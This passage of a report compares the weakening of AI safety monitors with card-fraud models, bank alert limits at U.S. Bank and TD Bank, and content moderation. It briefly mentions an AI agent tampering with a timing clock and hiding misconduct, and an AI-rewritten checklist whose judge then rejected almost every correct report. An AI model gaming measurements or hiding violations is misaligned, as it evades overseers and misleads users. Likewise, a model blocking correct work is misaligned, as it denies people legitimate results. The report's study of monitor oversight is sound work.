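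Retuning as soon as recent errors rose worked better than retuning on a fixed schedule in most of the setups tested. But the software received the average of three stored human scores immediately after every turn. A company whose reviewers see only flagged cases would have no human scores for the others.

### Alarm, audit and repair

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tests a way to detect such changes before anyone labels new cases. The method applies to safety classifiers, which read a user's message and a chatbot's reply and decide whether to block them. It adds small statistical models, called probes, that use the classifier's internal activity to estimate whether each verdict is right. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed violations, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was wrongly blocked. If a probe estimates that a verdict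 is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

Software also raises an alarm when these same estimates fall below set levels persistently more often than they do in normal traffic. In tests with the classifier Llama-Guard-3, Sandoval and Topcu gradually added harmful material of a kind that the probes hadn't been trained on. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new material had reached about 11.5% of the traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any new material.

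An alarm triggers an audit of 300 fresh cases. The system uses their labels to refit the probes, then tests them on another 300. Both samples come from the whole stream, including cases the classifier passed, so they avoid the gap that selective labels would leave. The repair succeeds if, compared with before the change, recall is at most five points lower and the share of harmless cases blocked is at most five points higher. Otherwise the audit grows to as many as 1,200 labels before the company resorts to retraining the classifier itself.

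Repairs succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them after the first audit. Half of all episodes needed no more than 600 labels, including those used for the test. When the researchers let the audit continue until they ran out of data, 87 episodes ended in a repair. A successful repair didn't always catch more violations. Recall rose in 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. Because each test contained few violations, the measured recall could easily be off by several points, about as much as the permitted loss.

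### Why retraining alone broke the standard

Sandoval and Topcu tried retraining the classifier in only one episode, after 13 audits had failed to produce a passing repair. They ran the training five times on the same 480 cases, changing only the random element. The table shows the average results on 3,420 other cases. The last two columns give *d′* (how well a judge tells violations from harmless cases) and *c* (lower when it is readier to block), calculated with the earlier formulas.

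| System | Violations caught | Harmless cases blocked | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.3% | 4.7% | 2.39 | 0.48 |
| Original with refitted probes | 78.6% | 3.2% | 2.64 | 0.53 |
| Retrained classifier | 82.5% | 7.5% | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Retrained with refitted probes | 79.1% | 3.1% | 2.67 | 0.53 |

Retraining raised recall by 6.3 points, but it also made the classifier block more harmless cases. On a test of 2,820 harmless cases, four of the five retrained versions exceeded the 6.9% limit. Since *d′* barely changed, retraining seems to have made the classifier more likely to block without making it better at distinguishing violations from harmless cases. Lowering the threshold would have a similar effect. With refitted probes, all five versions met the standard.

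But the original classifier also met the standard on this larger test, both with and without the probes. It had failed earlier because that test had only 300 cases. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the experiment therefore doesn't show that retraining was necessary.

These repairs didn't use human corrections either. The labels came from GPT-5 Nano, which applied a written policy and agreed with human annotators on 93% of cases in the dataset used for the repairs. Even with agreement that high, a monitor tuned to an AI judge can learn the judge's mistakes. Another classifier, WildGuard, initially agreed with the human labels in that dataset 98.7% of the time, partly because it had trained on some of the same cases. After the probes corrected WildGuard's verdicts, its agreement with GPT-5 Nano rose, but its agreement with the human labels fell to 95.7%.

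Losses can also accumulate over repeated repairs. The test result from each successful repair becomes the standard for the next, which may then lose up to five more points. A classifier that began with 81% recall could fall to 61% after four repairs without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original standard as well as the latest one would prevent this.

Each repair also adds the latest harmful material to the alarm's baseline, which changes what counts as normal traffic. In the longest series of repairs, such material made up 54% of the baseline after four rounds. The researchers then added fraud-related material, and the alarm did not go off. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the classifier was letting it through.

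## Evidence from card-fraud systems that learn from investigators

The repairs in the last experiment relied on another AI model's labels. Card companies have retrained their fraud monitors on human investigators' verdicts for more than a decade. They also get a second set of labels from customers who dispute payments they didn't make.

### A day's alerts

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system based on the one the team's industrial partner uses every day. Automatic checks and simple rules first refuse plainly wrong payments, such as those with an incorrect PIN, and let the rest through. A model then scores the accepted payments for risk, and investigators phone the cardholders whose payments score highest. If a cardholder didn't make the payment, the investigators block the card and usually check its other recent payments too. Their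 verdicts go back into the system, and the company typically retrains the model at the end of the day.

Investigators have time to check only a few payments. The others have no label until a cardholder notices a strange charge and disputes it, which may take weeks. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company assumes it was genuine and trains the model on it.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call the first part of this cycle the alert-feedback interaction. Today's model determines which payments the investigators check, and therefore which fresh labels tomorrow's model will learn from.

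The group had first tested the idea two years earlier, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015). The larger of the paper's two datasets contains 21.8 million payments by European cardholders between September 2013 and January 2014, of which 0.19% were fraudulent. The other contains 7.6 million payments from 2014. An average day in the larger dataset had about 160,000 payments and 304 frauds, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day. Even if all 100 alerts were correct, about two-thirds of the frauds would be discovered only through customers.

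### Two models instead of one

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on the investigators' 700 most recent verdicts, a week's worth. They trained a second on every payment from the 16 days before that, assuming that customers' complaints about those payments had arrived by then. The system averages the two models' estimates,

$$P(\text{fraud}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{feedback}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{delayed}}$$

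and sends the 100 riskiest payments to investigators. The researchers compared this with a single model trained on both sets of labels pooled together. The table shows the average share of alerts that were real frauds.

| Training labels | 2013–14 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both sets, pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
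| Two separate models, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

On the larger dataset, investigators would find about 70 frauds in their 100 alerts instead of 56, with no extra work. The gain was similar, about 12 or 13 points, when the researchers trained a separate model on each day of delayed labels. The 2017 paper, which covers more than 75 million payments, found larger gains. Compared with pooling, separate models raised precision from 54% to 75% on the 2013–14 data and from 61% to 77% on the 2014–15 data.

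These tests replayed old records and used the recorded label as the investigator's verdict. The simulated investigators therefore never made a mistake, so the results can't show what happens when real investigators defer to a score or become careless.

### Why the pooled model does worse

The pooled training data combined 700 verdicts with roughly 2.6 million older payments. Because fraud is so rare, the researchers balanced the data by giving each of the model's 100 decision trees every fraud, about 5,000 in all, and an equal number of randomly drawn genuine payments. About 300 of the 700 verdicts were false alarms, so an average tree would have received fewer than one of them. These false alarms are the genuine payments that look most like fraud. A model that rarely trains on them can learn to tell fraud from ordinary shopping, but it has few examples for telling fraud from the genuine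 payments that get sent to investigators.

The delayed labels are also at least a week old, and both customers and fraudsters change their habits, but this can't be the whole explanation. The 2017 paper included an idealised model with correct labels for every payment from the past week, which no real company could have. On the 2014–15 data, only 63% of its alerts were real frauds, compared with 77% for the two separate models. Its AUC was slightly higher (0.96 compared with 0.94) because it was better at ranking ordinary payments, which made up most of the data. A company choosing between monitors by AUC, as Compass does, would have picked the one that gave investigators more false alarms.

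The model trained only on investigators' verdicts was correct in 73% of its alerts, but its AUC was only 0.87 because it had learned from so few ordinary payments.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried importance weighting on the model trained on verdicts. This standard correction for unrepresentative data gives less weight to kinds of cases that are over-represented in the training data. Precision fell from 73% to 68% on one dataset and from 73% to 59% on the other. Risky-looking payments are the most likely to reach an investigator, so the correction reduced the influence of the examples most likely to be fraud.

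Investigators could gather more varied labels by checking some payments that look less suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rejected this as impractical because each such check would take time away from checking a payment more likely to be fraudulent. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines the same two kinds of model with an adjustable weight, but adds active learning, in which software picks some cases because their labels could improve the model.

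### Payments that never go through

In the system above, the model raises its alerts after a payment has gone through, so a cardholder can still dispute any fraud that investigators miss. If a company blocks the payment instead, there is no charge to dispute, and the company never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. This is a particularly severe case of selective labels. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Senthil Nathan describes the problem at Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses. A model retrained only on payments with known outcomes would have too few examples of fraud and would "forget" how to detect the kinds that earlier versions had blocked.

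In an example from *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about Stripe's methods, Stripe trains a model on 2013 payments and starts blocking payments that score above 50 out of 100. A year later it trains a new model in the same way, and the new one does much worse in testing. The first model had been removing fraud from the data that the second one learned from. Fraudsters may also have adapted, but Manapat says that doesn't explain such a large drop.

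Stripe's answer was to let a small random share of the suspicious payments through. In Manapat's simplest version, each payment that scores above 50 has a 5% chance of release. Stripe then waits to see whether the cardholder disputes it. Each released payment stands for 20 similar ones, because 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a million payments:

| Score | Payments | Outcome known | Known frauds | Weight | Estimated frauds |
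|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or below | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model's estimated precision is 80,000 out of 100,000, or 80%. Its estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe would get that recall if it released nothing. With the releases, 4,000 of the 80,000 frauds the model catches go through, so the system stops about 76,000 of the 90,000, or 84%.

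More generally, if payment *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of going through, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of frauds is

$$\hat{F} = \sum_{i\ \text{allowed}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Each fraud has a chance *pᵢ* of entering the sum and counts 1/*pᵢ* times when it does, so on average it counts once. The method works only if every payment has some chance of going through and the company knows that chance. Stripe can meet both conditions because it sets the chances itself. A system that sends investigators only the 100 riskiest payments fails the first condition.

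Stripe uses the same weights to retrain the model and to test a new threshold before adopting it. In a second example from Manapat, which has four payments with weights of 1, 1, 4 and 5, raising the threshold from 50 to 62 would increase precision from 56% to 100% and leave recall at 83%. An AI company that raised its monitor's threshold could make the same comparison if it had labels for cases scored above and below the old threshold.

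### The price of an honest estimate

To make this estimate, Stripe knowingly lets some fraud through. If each of the 4,000 released frauds cost $50 (a made-up figure), the estimate would cost $200,000, though 1,000 genuine customers could also complete purchases that Stripe would otherwise have blocked. Stripe reduces the cost by releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores.

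But a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release gets a weight of 10,000 if it goes through. Stripe's first charts of precision and recall covered the previous 90 days, and they jumped whenever a payment with such a large weight entered or left that period. A fraudster may also try the same card ten times in a row. Those attempts aren't independent evidence, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole session together.

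Fraud is also much rarer than in Manapat's first example. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongly blocked customers. Suppose the model catches 800 of the frauds. Releasing 5% of the 1,800 blocked payments would let through about 90, of which 40 would be fraudulent. The standard error of the estimated number of blocked frauds is

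$$\sqrt{\frac{800 \times 0.95}{0.05}} \approx 123$$

The estimate would usually fall between about 560 and 1,040, which puts recall between about 74% and 84%. Stripe handles billions of payments, so it can estimate recall much more precisely. A small company would have to let more fraud through or accept a rough estimate.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

Some newer systems estimate what would have happened to blocked payments instead of releasing any. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud-blocking system trained at eBay on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. A language model wrote the scoring code that rewarded the system for good decisions. The reward depended on whether fraud had occurred for approved payments and mainly on the newest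 risk model's score for blocked ones, with a lower threshold for blocking buyers from high-risk groups.

Qu and colleagues then tested the system on payments from April to July 2026. They measured precision as the share of blocked value that was fraudulent. With the threshold set to catch 80%, 85% or 90% of the fraud by value, the new system's precision was 4.7, 2.4 and 3.0 points higher than that of an older system trained only on approved payments. But at the 90% level, the older system did better in three of the four months taken separately.

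The fraud labels came from chargebacks, which are disputes that return the money to the cardholder. A blocked payment can't have a chargeback, so the test can't directly show whether the system classifies blocked payments correctly, even though they made up almost two-thirds of its training data. If the newest risk model is wrong about a group of buyers, the system will learn the same mistake, and eBay will receive no chargebacks from those buyers' blocked payments to correct it.

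*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system tested on payment data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. A language model rates each payment from 1 to 5, and the system blocks those rated 4 or 5. Once a week, a second model reviews past mistakes and suggests rules for changing borderline ratings. An ordinary program then tests each rule against payments whose outcomes are known, and adopts only those with enough evidence.

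Missed frauds are easy to find because customers report them, but a blocked payment has no outcome to show whether blocking it was a mistake. A new blocking rule therefore removes outcomes that could have been used to check it. Tan and colleagues use payments rated 3, which went through, as a stand-in for blocked payments rated 4.

The researchers replayed nine weeks of data containing 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, the weekly rules raised recall by 7.3 points and precision by 5.4, while the share of payments blocked rose only from 5.97% to 6.08%. For comparison, they tried a version that kept its lessons as free text, without testing them. That version blocked 15% of payments with Sonnet 4.6, 32% with Opus 4.5 and 41% with GPT-5.4. About 5% of the payments were fraudulent, so at least 87% of those GPT-5.4 blocked were genuine.

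This resembles what happened when Claude Opus rewrote security checklists without labels and the judge began rejecting almost every correct report. Tan and colleagues attribute this to overly broad lessons. One-sided feedback would push in the same direction, though they didn't test its effect separately. The feedback to a system that blocks payments is mostly about frauds it missed, which is a reason to make it stricter, whereas an AI auditor's reviewers mostly see false alarms.

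### Old labels and late labels

Even labels given in good faith can mislead when they arrive late. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a system that flagged accounts that weren't on the list of known fraudsters at the time. The platform later banned many of them in other fraud cases. Counting them as false positives would have understated the system's precision, and retraining on those labels would have taught it to ignore real fraud.

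Past enforcement decisions can also be unreliable labels. One task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business problems, asks an AI agent to work out which of 308 delivery couriers are stealing orders. GPT-6 Astra treated earlier enforcement decisions as the correct answers and built models that reached an AUC of 0.932 against them. That score measured how well the models reproduced past decisions, including any mistakes in them. The decisions were reliable in only one direction, and the company's data contained better evidence. The prompt had recommended using the enforcement history, so the case mainly shows how instructions can steer an agent towards biased labels.

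Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks how a company can tell whether its evidence is recent enough to let a model approve or block payments alone. Deng proves that old labels can't answer this without an assumption about how fast things change. To show this, Deng compares two possible worlds with identical records so far. The model is wrong about every payment it now handles automatically in one world and about none in the other, and no calculation can distinguish the two until new labels arrive.

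Deng therefore has the company audit a random sample of cases and state in advance how much the error rate might rise as the labels age. The model may act alone only if

$$\text{upper limit on past errors} + L \times \text{average age of labels} \le \text{permitted error rate}$$

where *L* is the assumed rise per day. Suppose the audits show that at most 0.6% of automatic approvals were frauds, *L* is 0.01 percentage points, and the company permits 1%. Labels that are 30 days old give a total of 0.9%, which passes. At 60 days the total is 1.2%, and the cases go back to analysts. The difficulty is choosing *L*, because changes in the risk scores can't reveal it.

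In simulated audits on three financial datasets, with *L* set to zero, the model could handle 67% to 84% of cases. Analysts still had to review 24% to 46% of cases, including audits of cases the model had handled. Auditing too few cases delayed automation, and auditing too many eventually gave analysts more work than it saved.

### When no customer complains

Card fraud differs from AI auditing mainly because it has a victim who can check the bill. Investigators typically assume that customers will report the frauds the system misses, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015) note. Some cardholders must overlook small fraudulent charges, and the company then trains its system on those charges labeled as genuine payments. But cardholders do report many of the missed frauds, and their reports provide correct labels. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that card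 issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, so the company knows how long to wait for these labels.

When an AI agent tampers with the clock that measures its program's speed, nobody receives a bill that reveals it, as a cardholder might after fraud. The user may be pleased with the result. Some victims do notice a violation, such as a person whose files an agent deletes, but an agent that hides its misconduct well may never prompt a complaint.

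The earlier formula for repeated retuning, with reviewers wrongly overturning 5% of real flags each round, shows how much such reports could matter. If cardholders report 80% of missed frauds and the monitor learns from all of them, recall settles at 94%. If users report only 1% of an AI agent's missed violations, recall settles at 17%. Both reporting rates are made up, but they show how regular customer reports can keep a monitor's recall high despite reviewing mistakes that would otherwise steadily lower it.

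Insurance fraud may be a closer comparison. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that insurers observe fraud only in the claims they investigate, so investigating familiar schemes leaves less time to learn about new ones. A company without labels can watch for unusual data, but according to research summarised in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), it can detect only changes in the cases themselves, not changes in which cases are violations.

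Stripe's method is also harder to apply to an AI auditor's misses. Stripe lets through payments that are quite likely to be fraudulent and waits for the cardholder to supply the label, whereas an AI company would have to pay someone to judge transcripts that its monitor did not flag. In the first example, reading a random 5% of the unflagged transcripts would take about 79 hours and turn up one missed violation on average, with a 36% chance of finding none.

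Incentives also differ between card fraud and AI auditing. Manapat describes merchants who complain when Stripe blocks good customers, which puts pressure on the company to raise its threshold. But the same merchants usually bear the loss when fraud gets through, so they also have reason to want it caught. A team waiting to launch an AI product is delayed by every false alarm but may suffer no harm from a missed violation. A bank that searches its own customers' accounts for money laundering can face a similar imbalance, since a customer it fails to flag may continue to bring in business.

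## Regulators' findings on banks that limited their own alerts

US law requires banks to watch their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and to report what they find. Banks pay for the investigators, but the public gets most of the benefit, so a bank can save money by looking less closely. In cases against U.S. Bank in 2018 and TD Bank in 2024, the government obtained memos, minutes and chat messages in which staff discussed how many alerts the bank could afford to investigate.

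### How a bank can find out what it misses

Banks use software to check transactions against rules, which many banks call scenarios. One rule at TD Bank, for example, looked for personal accounts that took in more than $10,000 within five days. A match raises an alert, which an analyst either closes or passes on for further investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days. The report doesn't prove a crime, so even a confirmed alert reflects only the judgment of the bank's own staff.

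Banks can estimate some of their misses with below-threshold testing. Investigators review a sample of cases that fell just short of raising an alert, and work out what share of them, *m*, should have led to a report. Suppose the bank considers a missed report *k* times as bad as a wasted review. Lowering the threshold to take in these cases is then worthwhile if

$$k\,m > 1-m, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad m > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

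In the first example of AI monitoring, raising the threshold removed 416 flags, 20 of them real, so *m* was about 5%. With Turan's penalties of 50 for a dangerous miss and 1 for a needless question, the cut-off is 2%, and the company should have kept those flags. If the penalty for a miss is only 5, the cut-off is about 17%, and the company was right to drop them.

The test covers only the cases it samples, so it can't reveal violations that score far below the threshold or occur in transactions the software never reads.

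### Alert limits at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank began using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace in 2004, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as accurate. One part of the system scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank investigated a fixed number of alerts rather than everything above a chosen score. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. Under a quota like this, the score needed to trigger an investigation rises when suspicious activity increases, because the number of investigations stays the same.

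The bank also ran 22 rules, which it called queries, and capped the six that usually produced the most alerts. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), once a query had raised an alert on an account, no query could raise another for 90 days, however suspicious the account's later activity. A review of just three queries in 2013 found that the 90-day limit had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

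In internal memos, the bank usually justified the smaller quota on the grounds that queries were more likely to detect suspicious activity. That was a reasonable argument for moving investigators to the queries, but the bank also capped the busiest queries without recording a reason in the minutes. Notes from as early as 2005 described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators.

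### The tests that the bank stopped

U.S. Bank had been testing below its alert thresholds since at least 2007. In a December 2009 memo, its anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 cases just below the threshold had led to reports. The memo listed the rate as 26%, but it was 36%. By November 2011, the average rates for the four queries under test ranged from 30% to 80%. Even at 30%, keeping the threshold made sense only if the bank considered a missed report less than about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted review.

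Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have the staff to investigate more alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The reason given in the minutes was that a "majority" of the suspicious customers the tests found would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted to a colleague that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. The colleague, who wrote the minutes, left out the real reason partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

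Unlike the company in the ten-round example, U.S. Bank had measured some of its misses and then chose to stop measuring them. This was capture rather than drift, because the bank saved money by investigating fewer alerts and its management controlled the limit on alerts.

Several people had warned against the caps. The 2009 memo said staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and that a regulator could easily argue that the test results called for more alerts. It projected 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007 and 123% more law enforcement inquiries, but only 15.6% more staff. After a second memo, the bank hired two investigators. An OCC examiner repeatedly warned officials not to base the level of monitoring on the size of the staff. When new managers prepared a presentation for the chief executive in 2013, the long-serving compliance chief removed the references to alert caps.

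One of those new managers had ordered the bank to end its monthly quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed scores, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, as the quota had. The scores looked like thresholds for risk, but the system raised between 380 and 610 alerts a month. A regulator would have had to ask how the bank chose the scores to learn that they were based on the old quota.

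Commercial interests could also affect the review of a single alert. In 2011 the software flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender later convicted of money laundering. An analyst asked the branch to explain the withdrawals. A branch employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship", and the analyst closed the alert without an explanation as the 30-day deadline approached. Tucker's accounts brought the bank an estimated $2 million to $3 million in profit that year. If the bank had trained a model on its analysts' decisions, this decision would have trained it to treat such withdrawals as harmless.

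### What the limits had hidden

After the OCC took action in 2015, U.S. Bank reanalysed old transactions without the limits. The review covered only about six months for each faulty practice, but the bank found 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of those reports to alert suppression. Most of the others involved high-risk customers or money transfers that the software hadn't monitored.

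The reanalysis led to about one report for every 11 new alerts, or 9%, far below the 30% to 80% in the earlier tests. Those tests had sampled cases very close to the threshold, for only four queries, while the reanalysis covered a much wider range of activity. A bank that applied the rate from such tests to all its unflagged cases would therefore greatly overestimate how many reportable ones it had missed.

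U.S. Bancorp's penalties totaled $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists a $453 million forfeiture, $75 million for the OCC and $70 million for FinCEN. The Federal Reserve imposed the remaining $15 million, according to BankBeat's *U.S. Bancorp fined for BSA/AML risk management lapses*.

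An independent check of SearchSpace would have cost far less. The employee who ran the system estimated at least "tens of thousands" of dollars. He wrote the bank's validation reports himself and had a colleague sign them, assuring the colleague that signing didn't mean validating anything.

### A flat budget at TD Bank

TD Bank's executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", according to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted when it pleaded guilty. No department, including the anti-money-laundering department, could spend more than it had the year before. The bank spent less on its US monitoring programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

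The bank caused much of the harm by failing to update its monitor. From about 2011, the monitor skipped most cheques and all domestic payments through ACH, the network that US banks use for wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank left 92% of its transactions unmonitored. These were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. The figures don't measure how much crime the bank missed, because many of the transactions were low-risk.

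The Department of Justice found that TD Bank added no new monitoring rules from at least 2014 until late 2022, though FinCEN dates the last rules added before that gap to between 2013 and 2015. In 2017 the bank introduced Zelle, a service that lets people send each other money by phone. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing rules for wire transfers, which flagged more than $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out within five days. But personal customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the rules could catch almost none of those customers.

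Failing to update a monitor can also make loosening it seem justified. Suppose the monitor in the first example raises 80 real flags and 495 false ones, and then half of the violations move to a payment type it doesn't cover. It now raises 40 real flags and still raises 495 false ones. Recall falls from 80% to 40%, and precision falls from 14% to about 7%. A manager who sees only the queue of flags may think the monitor has become too sensitive and raise the threshold, which would make it miss even more violations.

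### When the bank did change its rules

TD Bank also actively loosened its monitoring, removing at least nine rules during the period the Department of Justice examined. For high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), staff could therefore remove countries that were no longer high-risk but couldn't add new ones. Each removal might have been justified, but a policy that allows only removals will reduce monitoring even when the risk is growing. Asgari and colleagues' delete-only checklists have the same weakness.

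In about 2011 the bank switched off several rules on large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate them and switch them back on. They stayed off until late 2022, and in that time two criminal networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that the rules might have flagged. An expiry date on the original decision would have forced someone to justify each extension.

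A reference set can expose harmful loosening, but it may miss a failure to update, because an old set may contain nothing like a Zelle payment. Finding this gap requires sampling all of the bank's activity, including the types the monitor doesn't read.

The budget also affected the people who reviewed alerts. FinCEN found that TD Bank had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. When a senior executive questioned in 2019 whether the department had enough resources, its global head responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

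After another bank, evidently U.S. Bank, reached a settlement in February 2018, a TD Bank executive assured an oversight committee that her staff did a lot of testing below each threshold. But her staff had effectively stopped this testing by the start of 2018, and from 2018 to 2022 they tested only one of about 40 rules.

According to the Department of Justice, money-laundering networks moved at least $671 million in suspected criminal proceeds through TD Bank. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, had tried many banks and said TD Bank had by far the most permissive policies. Weak monitoring can therefore attract more violations as well as miss existing ones. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports a $1.8 billion criminal settlement. FinCEN announced a separate $1.3 billion penalty, and OCC (2024) announced one of $450 million.

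### When fewer alerts are reasonable

A bank could reply that most money-laundering alerts don't lead to a report. U.S. Bank's reanalysis supports this, since about 10 in 11 of the new alerts didn't (or slightly fewer, if some reports covered several alerts). If each alert took an hour to review, which is a made-up figure, all 24,179 would occupy about 27 people for six months, and adding them would nearly double the bank's 2012 team.

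Regulators also expect banks to tune their rules. The Department of Justice's documents on U.S. Bank call for managers to review and test thresholds so that the thresholds suit the bank's risks. At TD Bank, a consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff couldn't concentrate on high-risk customers. Better tuning might have reduced the workload and helped staff catch more crime.

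A limit on alerts is therefore not enough to show capture. Every bank has a limited number of investigators, and Turan's simulation suggests that overloading them can make the results worse. The evidence against U.S. Bank is much stronger because the bank's own tests had shown that investigating more alerts would be productive, and the bank responded by ending them. FinCEN had also told the industry that it considered caps based on staffing reckless.

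These cases can't show how common such behaviour is, because regulators bring large cases against banks with serious failures, and a bank that reduces its alerts carefully would not normally appear in an enforcement record. Both banks also relied mainly on rules that people adjusted by hand, unlike the card-fraud models that learn from investigators' verdicts. The records show how a budget can influence the people who set thresholds, but not how far a model would learn leniency from analysts who close alerts too readily.

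### Records that make a change defensible

According to the Department of Justice's documents, a sound monitoring system should have managers who document why each threshold suits the bank's risks, someone independent to validate it, and enough staff for the bank's transactions and risks. U.S. Bank's minutes contained a false reason, which shows that a written reason isn't enough. An outsider could have disproved it only with access to the sample on which the word "majority" was based.

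For the AI monitor in the first example, a useful record would state who asked to raise the threshold, who accepted the extra misses, and why, including any shortage of reviewers. It would also include a date for another test and a random sample of the 416 flags that the change would remove, with reviewers' verdicts and enough detail for someone else to check them. The sample should be large enough to contain some of the 20 violations, since a sample of only 50 flags would have about a 7% chance of containing none.

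US regulators have recently given banks more freedom over such decisions. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. The new version also replaces a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Adopt Principles-Based Revisions to Guidance* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which would include U.S. Bank and TD Bank. But OCC (2026) states that the guidance isn't enforceable and that examiners won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC describes as new and rapidly evolving.

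FinCEN (2026) proposed its own changes the same month. Banks could shift more resources from lower-risk to higher-risk activity, and banking regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions against banks. Enforcement would focus on significant or systemic failures. FinCEN's proposal also encourages banks to use AI, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

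This flexibility could help a bank replace outdated rules like those that flooded TD Bank's analysts. But U.S. Bank also said it was moving resources to more productive work when it cut its monthly quota, so a bank that only wants fewer alerts could give the same reason. Test results would help a regulator tell a bank that is improving its rules from one that only wants fewer alerts.

The proposal keeps the requirement for independent testing, but McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* reports that auditors should not substitute their subjective judgment for a bank's decisions about programme design. A bank might argue that an alert limit is one of those decisions. An auditor could still sample cases just below the limit and count how many the bank's own investigators would have reported.

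## Company documents and measurements from content moderation

Unlike the two banks, social networks train models on their reviewers' decisions. They have a similar conflict of interest, because they pay for moderation and can earn money from the posts and advertisements it would remove. Leaked documents and published figures from Pinterest, YouTube and Meta (called Facebook until 2021) show several ways a standard can loosen.

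### From one decision to the next queue

A moderator's decision to remove a post or leave it up also becomes a labelled example. The company trains a classifier on many such examples and uses it to score new posts. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) describes how Facebook used such technology. Facebook removed posts automatically only when it was confident that they broke the rules, showed some doubtful posts to fewer people, and sent others to reviewers. The classifier therefore influences which posts moderators see, and so which new labels the company can train on.

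Pinterest, an image-sharing site, described its own system in *PinSieve*, published in August 2026. Simple models settle the easy cases. A larger model then reads the image and text of each remaining item and scores it for one type of low-quality content. Items below a threshold pass without review, and people check the rest. The new model passed 42% of these harder items, compared with 20% under the previous system. It missed an estimated 13% of the low-quality items, slightly fewer than before.

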